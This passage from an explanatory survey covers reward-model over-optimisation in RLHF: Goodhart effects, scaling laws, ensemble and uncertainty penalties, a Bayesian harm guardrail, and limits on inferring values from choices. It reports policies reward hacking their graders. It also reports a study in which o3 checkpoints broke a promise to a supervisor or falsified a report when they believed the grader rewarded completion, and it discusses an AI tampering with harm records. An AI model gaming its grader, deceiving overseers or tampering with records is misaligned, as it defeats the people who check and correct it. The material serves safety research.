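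A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ when x is large, while quality is still normally distributed. The chance of an error above 10 is then one in 1,000, but the chance that quality and error both exceed 5 is about one in 440 million. An answer that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives answers no better than average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

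A KL penalty may not prevent this. Under the 1/x³ rule, the starting model gives an answer with an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that gives such answers once in 10,000, and otherwise copies the starting model, raises the average score by at least 100 points. True quality hardly changes, since 9,999 out of 10,000 answers are the same as before. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.003, because the divergence counts the high-error answers in proportion to how often the policy gives them. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow the average error to rise by less than 0.1.

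Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like this exist whenever the score has a heavy tail, but not that training will find them. Capping the score would remove the tail but can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward has no reason to take account of enormous gains or losses.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a language model's ordinary answers, but the language model would almost never have written it. Giving it in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic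 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. There is therefore little evidence of this kind of catastrophic failure in current reward models, but developers should still test for it.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Yet in experiments quality often peaks and then falls, even though the reward models look light-tailed. They suspect this happens because the errors are not independent of quality. The reward model may overrate features that make answers worse.

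A simple example produces the same peak. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers exactly correctly, and the quality of those answers follows a standard normal distribution. The remaining answer is long and repetitive and has a true quality of −2, but the reward model scores it 6. The table shows the result of drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

| n | Expected score | Expected quality |
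|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | −2.0 |

When the highest-scoring of 10 answers is picked, the score is a good guide to quality because the repetitive answers it overrates rarely appear. When there are 10,000 answers to pick from, a repetitive one nearly always appears and is picked, and the scores alone don't show that quality has started to fall.

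### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train and check smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

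The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted to each experiment. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The square root appears because moving the mean of a normal distribution by m standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2, so the achievable gain grows in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues connect a with the ordinary loss from selecting noise, as in the first example. They attribute b mainly to the policy reaching answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

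For best-of-n, the gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), then falls to zero at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Since the divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers. At n = 60,000 the divergence is 10, and the gain has fallen only from 1.25 to 1.16. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n moves away from the starting model so slowly that, with constants like these, severe over-optimisation is hardly practical. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

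Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still predicted the results well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one interior peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Under those conditions, developers who see true quality fall after a peak need not look for a higher peak with stronger selection.

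### What moves the peak?

As reward models got larger, b fell roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. In the best-of-n formula, halving b doubles both the height of the peak and the d at which it occurs. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

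Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, so the larger one did not over-optimise faster. It gained less because it started from a higher level.

The KL penalty did not improve a policy's gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be too high or needlessly low for the other.

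Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. This answers the question Rafailov and colleagues left open about the late decline in one of their DPO runs.

These experiments measured how well small models imitate a large one. They leave out any gap between the large model's scores and what people want, so the total loss could be greater with human raters.

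### Measurements on newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and focused on the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people. The learned reward models were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the n at which the true score peaked.

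The height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow. They derive this from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N). If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations.

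The formula also implies that developers should let the policy move further from the starting model as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M. Moving beyond that brings no further gain and exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors.

For the smallest reward model, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak height and a plain logarithm 99.0 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish the two. They do rule out growth in proportion to M (57 per cent) or its square root (80 per cent). The pattern also held when the researchers sampled the simulated judge's choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed a third of the labels. But they used a fixed set of comparisons and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the result may not hold when developers keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

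Gao and colleagues had predicted that this would help. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds, retrain the reward model after each one, and a and b stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gives an extra gain of b × d × log k. Going from one round to three would add 1.1bd, and adding another 1.1bd would take nine rounds in total. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a simulated judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and no strategy eliminated the problem.

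Developers of large systems also limit how hard they optimise these scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, reports that the developers used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. For general questions, they used a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model. They included its scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they had found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

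A judge's approval can also keep rising while other measures get worse, as when Oh and colleagues' judge preferred empty answers.

### Why isn't a low average error enough?

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its average error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any given data distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough average error guarantees a good optimised policy. But for any fixed nonzero error level, however small, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have an average error below that level and still lead to a very bad policy.

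A small example shows both halves of the result. Suppose a reward model is right about every answer except one, which it scores at 6 although its true value is −2. The other answers are worth at most 5. If the misjudged answer makes up one in a million of the test data, the average error is only 0.000008. But a policy that maximises the score will always give that answer.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues show that similar problems remain with the kind of penalty used in RLHF. In the example, a policy that always gives the misjudged answer has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.28 points, less than the answer's 1-point lead. A larger β would prevent the mistake, but it would equally discourage an excellent answer that was just as rare, because the penalty depends on an answer's rarity, not its quality.

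For the other half, suppose there are only 100 possible answers, each equally common in the test data. If the average error is 0.001, the errors on all 100 answers add up to 0.1. The policy's choice is then at most 0.1 worse than the best answer, because the score can't overrate one and underrate the other by more than 0.1 in total. This guarantee is useless in practice for language models. Kwa and colleagues count more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the modest length they searched, so some must be so rare that no achievable average error would limit the mistakes on them.

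The theorem concerns the worst case, and an actual reward model may be far from it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed different patterns of error and found that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. When those scores are wrong, the policy may look fine at a small divergence and then collapse at a larger one. A reward model that can tell excellent answers from good ones can guide training well even if it misranks poor ones.

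*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the starting model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between those answers' scores can then produce faster improvement. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfect ranking is always optimal for it.

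### When a model has learned about its grader

In all these cases, optimisation finds the errors even if the policy has no information about how the scoring works. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, but warned that more capable systems might do so, and that the formulas in their paper might then fail.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a more powerful system for a related tendency, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

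To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

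Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

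| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion did not make the model more dishonest. The large change came from the documents that described a grader rewarding honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

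They also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over what users or OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted or what an invented EU law required. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of the other three, which makes it less likely that later versions were just more responsive to the documents in general.

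The graders in this study are not examples of preference learning. The documents describe a fictional program that scores code in training with verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues suggest that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, and they do not say in their main account that any of o3's real graders were learned from people's comparisons. Their definition of a grader includes reward models, so RLHF could in principle produce the same tendency, but these experiments do not show that it does. The experiments also cover a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

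If reward-seeking arises in RLHF, collecting more comparisons may not remove it. Developers usually address a flawed score by adding training examples where it conflicts with their intention and correcting it on those examples. But a model that correctly anticipates the corrected score will also do well on them, so training on them does not favour a model that follows the intention instead.

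## Can caution about uncertain scores prevent over-optimisation?

If more training examples cannot remove every error from a score, developers can lower the scores most likely to be wrong. The usual sign of a likely error is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question. The first answer is clear and correct. The second has an odd format, and two models badly overrate it. The third is full of repetition, and all five overrate it.

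| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Odd | 0.5 | 7, 6, 1, 0, 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetitive | −1.0 | 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The mean ranks the odd answer above the clear one. A cautious rule can correct this by subtracting a penalty, giving r − ku or r − ku², where r is the mean, u is the standard deviation and k is a constant the developers choose. It can also use the lowest of the five scores, or filter the answers by discarding any whose u exceeds some limit, such as 1, and choosing the best of the rest. All of these rules rank the clear answer above the odd one, but the repetitive answer still ranks first because the models give it similarly high scores.

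### Results from 2023 and 2024

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the penalty and the lowest-score rule using Gao and colleagues' method for measuring over-optimisation, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In their main experiments, they trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on the same comparisons. These models started from the same language model and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training data. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between raters.

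In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles beat a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The plain mean achieved much of this gain too, so a good part of it comes from averaging. But with noisy labels, using the mean eventually led to over-optimisation, while using either of the two cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required a β of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Training on the ensemble's mean score moved the policy towards answers that only some of the models overrated, and the cautious rules limited this. With noisy labels, the variance of the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean,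 but only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) estimated uncertainty from a posterior instead of an ensemble. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters using a low-rank adapter, then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. In one example of over-optimisation, a policy trained for too long answered a question about a charitable company by repeating phrases such as "ensure integrity and quality". The small reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the large reward model used in place of human judges scored it −0.9.

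In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the large model's score eventually fell when the small model chose answers without an uncertainty penalty. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the small model's score gave considerably better results. An ensemble did better than a single unpenalised model, and an ensemble with a Laplace penalty on each member did better still. Yang and colleagues present these comparisons as curves and give no summary figure for the gain.

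They found little difference between subtracting the uncertainty u from the score and subtracting u², but the choice can matter far from the data. Suppose a reward model has learned that each extra paragraph is worth 1 point, with an uncertainty of 0.1. If it extrapolates linearly, 100 extra paragraphs are worth 100 points, with an uncertainty of 10. Subtracting u leaves 90 points, and the score keeps rising with length. Subtracting u² leaves 0, and the score peaks at 50 extra paragraphs. Neither rule identifies the length at which readers lose patience, because no comparison included answers that long.

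### What ensembles missed

Coste and colleagues used labels from a model, with random errors added. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that the members of an ensemble are too alike when they all start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times.

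On ordinary test data, the resulting reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. This variety helped in best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models. A still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's in 85.3 per cent of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. Both ensembles used the plain mean of their members' scores, which usually did about as well as any other rule. Using the lowest score was worse overall.

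Reinforcement learning still exploited the errors that all members of the ensemble shared. In a set of comparisons about helpfulness, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality. When it was trained for factual accuracy, they got shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

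Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that an ensemble's members tend to differ on close calls near their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. They suggest that dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness, and recommend methods that account for distance from the data, including Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian processes.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what helps to predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were usually far from the starting model's answers in this compressed form. Developers can penalise that distance during training, or flag an answer if fewer than 1 in 100 of the starting model's answers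 would be as far away. This could catch the repetitive answer in the table, which disagreement cannot. But an excellent answer of a new kind may be just as far away, much as Brown and colleagues' best Breakout policy looked riskier than one that did nothing.

Penalties based on disagreement between reward models assume that the error in a reward is, on average, no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha (2026) states this assumption openly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small grid worlds and simulated robotics tasks. The assumption fails when every reward model makes the same large error, because the models then agree and the measured uncertainty is small.

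### How much is another judge worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose there are J judges, which may be reward models or language models that score answers. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ.

The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρs², so:

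variance of the average error = s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges, an error correlation of 0.6 and s² = 1, the variance of their average score is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.6)/25 = 0.68. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2. Adding judges shrinks the 1/J term, but the variance never falls below ρs², which is 0.6 here.

Equivalently, J judges with correlation ρ do as well as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, five judges do as well as about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred do as well as about 1.7.

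The table applies this to the earlier example of picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers, where quality and each judge's error are both standard normal.

| Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Variance of average error | Expected quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 5, correlation 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 100, correlation 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 5, independent | 5 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
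| Perfect judge | – | 0 | 2.5 |

Choosing from more answers can cancel the benefit of averaging several judges' scores. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer is overrated by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant added to every answer's score. Here n is the number of answers and, when the errors are normal, v is the variance of the judges' average error. The limit is the same for one judge choosing from 100 answers, the five correlated judges choosing from about 870, and five independent judges choosing from 10 billion.

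A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. In one of the paper's tests, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. But Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another language-model judge. Any independent mistakes by that judge would have counted as errors shared by the other four, so the four may be equivalent to somewhat more than 1.5.

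In another test, five judges chose from 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems, and both the lowest-score rule and an uncertainty penalty chose one for 13. The best single judge chose correctly for 9, and a perfect judge would have done so for 44. The results show no sign of a large benefit from caution, but the test could easily have missed a modest one because the answers came from a very small model that was right only 3 per cent of the time.

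### Why can't the scores reveal a shared error?

Disagreement among judges measures only the part of their error that averaging removes. With five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, each judge's error variance of 1 splits into 0.68 that remains in the average and 0.32 that appears as disagreement. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the variance of the average's error rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. The judges then look more reliable because they agree more, but their average is less accurate.

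Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can fix this. Each score is an answer's true quality plus a judge's error. For any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the answers the system might give, adding h to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same.

In the opening example, all five models score the repetitive answer at about 4. Its quality could be 4, with errors near zero, or −1, with errors near 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so the mean, the lowest score, the penalty and the filter each give the same result in both. A more elaborate rule would have the same limit unless its designers added an assumption about which errors are likely.

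Telling the two cases apart requires an outside check, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code or a new human judgement. One imperfect check is not enough to measure the error the judges share, because the check's own mistakes affect its difference from every judge equally and so look like shared error. If the judges' average error has variance 0.68 and the check's error has variance 0.5, the difference between them has variance 1.18.

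Two checks with independent errors solve this problem. For each answer, we subtract each check's score from the ensemble's average and multiply the two differences. When we average these products over many answers, the checks' independent errors cancel and only the 0.68 remains, provided that those errors are also unrelated to the judges' errors.

Finding two such checks is difficult where people's preferences matter most. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality there. The paper's guarantee was also too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. A useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

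### What does a very large ensemble converge to?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), includes a theorem that sounds more encouraging. Suppose developers train n reward models independently by the same random procedure, average their scores, and find the best policy for that average with a KL penalty. The procedure's *expected* score is the average over every reward model it might produce. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of the best policy for this expected score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

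The limit is the best possible policy if the expected score equals the true reward. If the procedure tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, the expected score overrates lists too, and a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to one that exploits this error. Averaging removes differences between training runs but not the errors they share, so the theorem agrees with Afrin and Shihab's result.

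Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show why a weak KL penalty amplifies the remaining error. With β at 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored answer by about 22,000 in the optimal policy under the penalty. This exponential effect of β also makes the convergence guarantee very loose. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the constant that multiplies the error in the scores can be nearly five billion. Even after dividing by √n, the bound is too large to guarantee anything for an ensemble of realistic size. This is a worst case, and the paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

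### Can caution make exploitation worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that cautious early training makes a policy more likely to exploit a reward model later. Caution here means a high β in DPO, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, rather than a penalty on uncertain scores. The researchers trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a fixed set of comparisons, with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each copy on mathematics problems using the average score of three small reward models, and tracked how often its answers were right.

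The measure of damage adds up the amounts by which the learned score exceeded accuracy, each taken relative to its own starting value. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious copy, 43.0 for the next and 145.8 for the most cautious, which is almost five times the lowest total.

This is weak evidence. The researchers tried only three values of β and reported no repeated runs. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

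The damage measure is a more serious problem. For most of the training, relative accuracy was higher than the relative learned score, which is the opposite of over-optimisation, and the measure doesn't count those periods. At one point the gap for the least cautious copy reached about −3 million. This could happen if the starting accuracy was zero, so that the calculation divided by only the tiny constant the researchers had added to avoid an error.

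Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leads it into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the three copies' answers were almost equally varied before the later training, with entropies of 0.81 to 0.82. In the proof in the paper's appendix, entropy also rises with β, which contradicts the paper's claim. A policy that stays close to its starting model might still be easier to push into errors later, but this experiment does not establish that. A better test would vary β only in the early stage and repeat each run several times.

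### Guarding against the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Coste and colleagues point out that the lowest-score rule protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one reward model does not overrate it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what would guarantee that a set of hypotheses includes one that avoids this kind of error. They study a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the action is too likely to cause harm.

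They illustrate this with a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose four equally credible members put the probability of harm at 1, 1, 2 and 40 per cent. The average is 11 per cent, which is far too low if the last member is right. The highest estimate, 40 per cent, cannot be lower than the correct member's.

If the guardrail checked every one of thousands of hypotheses, some absurd one would lead it to block almost any action, so it checks only plausible ones. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then blocks the action if the probability of harm under any remaining hypothesis is above the chosen limit.

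The guarantee depends on how far the posterior of the true hypothesis can fall. Suppose its prior is 1 in 1,000, so the inverse of its probability starts at 1,000. When the data come from the true hypothesis, this inverse never rises on average as more data arrive. A positive quantity with that property has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, so there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the posterior never falls below 1 in 100,000. If c is smaller than that, then with at least the same probability the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis throughout, and the highest estimate of harm is never too low. In general, c must be less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis for the guarantee to fail with probability at most δ.

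The guarantee holds even when the system's own actions change the data it sees, but it makes the guardrail too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too large. The machine had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee required c to be below about 0.00005. With a very low c, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. With c close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With c in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging the probability of harm over the posterior.

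The prior must also include hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypothesis that an action is harmful when harm occurs with the hypothesis that it is harmful when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, more data never changes the relative probability of the two, which is Afrin and Shihab's problem again. A system could then tamper with the records to avoid harm as the second hypothesis defines it. But if both hypotheses have enough prior probability for the chosen c, the guardrail keeps both. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

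An ordinary ensemble of reward models gives no such assurance, because members trained in similar ways on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. With a prior broad enough to include the alternatives, c would have to be much lower, which would block more harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the posterior with neural networks. They list one problem as still open, which is how to stop the system that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the estimate of harm.

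If the prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability, no positive c is small enough and the guarantee no longer holds. For human values, this can happen when every hypothesis makes the same wrong assumption about how people choose.

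## Can values be recovered from choices if people err systematically?

Suppose raters value an accurate answer more than a flattering one, but flattery sways them as they read, so they pick the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time. An observer considers the two hypotheses from the earlier example: raters value the accurate answer one unit more than the flattering one, or one unit less. As before, each pick shifts the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7, towards the hypothesis it fits better.

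In 100 comparisons, we expect 60 flattering picks and 40 accurate ones. The 20 extra flattering picks bring the odds to e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1, in favour of the false hypothesis. The count varies by chance, but the odds favour the true hypothesis only about 2 per cent of the time. More data makes this worse. With 1,000 comparisons, we expect odds of e²⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis.

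Allowing reward gaps of any size doesn't help. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 40/60, or about −0.4. With a flat prior, the observer's 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0 after 100 comparisons and from about −0.5 to −0.3 after 1,000. The true gap of 1 is outside both.

The observer needs a choice model that includes the pull of flattery. Suppose picks depend on g − b, where g is the gap in value and b is the strength of the pull. The comparisons show only that g − b is about −0.4, which fits either a gap of 1 with a pull of 1.4 or a gap of −0.4 with no pull. If the observer starts with independent standard normal priors for g and b, even unlimited comparisons leave a standard deviation of 0.7 for g and a 39 per cent probability that raters value accuracy more. Only a different kind of evidence could reduce this uncertainty.

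### Why not infer the errors as well?

When we add b to the model, we assume that we already know what kind of error people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer people's values and errors together without such assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, bias and forgetfulness. They also assume the best possible data, where the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

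Imagine an amateur chess player whose every move the observer can predict. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win but plays imperfectly | R | Imperfect | Stronger moves |
| Wants to lose but is bad at losing | −R | Anti-rational | Weaker moves |
| Plays from habit | Zero for everything | Ignores the reward | None |
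| Wants to make exactly these moves | 1 for each move the player would make, 0 for the rest | Perfectly rational | None |

All four predict the same moves, so the likelihoods are equal and Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. Any reward function fits if we pair it with a planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed moves.

An AI that cannot rule out any reward function cannot act safely on the player's behalf. Suppose it must choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1, so the most it can lose by choosing the worse one is 2. It will take one of them at most half the time, and if that action is worth 1 and the other −1, the AI loses at least 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy risks at least half the largest possible loss.

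When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The habit explanation and the explanation in which the player wants exactly these moves are both barely longer than that program. The explanation in which the player wants to lose is about as long as the one in which the player wants to win, because it only adds two minus signs.

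The last step is that the explanation we would accept as reasonable is longer than the shortest ones. It has to specify human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also contains judgements that the behaviour alone doesn't determine, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

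Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but do not prove it, and it is the easiest one to dispute. If goals and planning really do produce the player's moves, the shortest program for the moves may contain them. The true explanation would then be about as short as the habit one, which would not be enough to favour it. The brain may also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a reward function and a planner. The problem of the minus signs remains either way. A simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of length, so a ten-bit difference would give odds of about 1,000 to 1, but nothing guarantees that the true explanation is the shorter one.

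People often agree about each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that did not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

### What can assumptions about error achieve?

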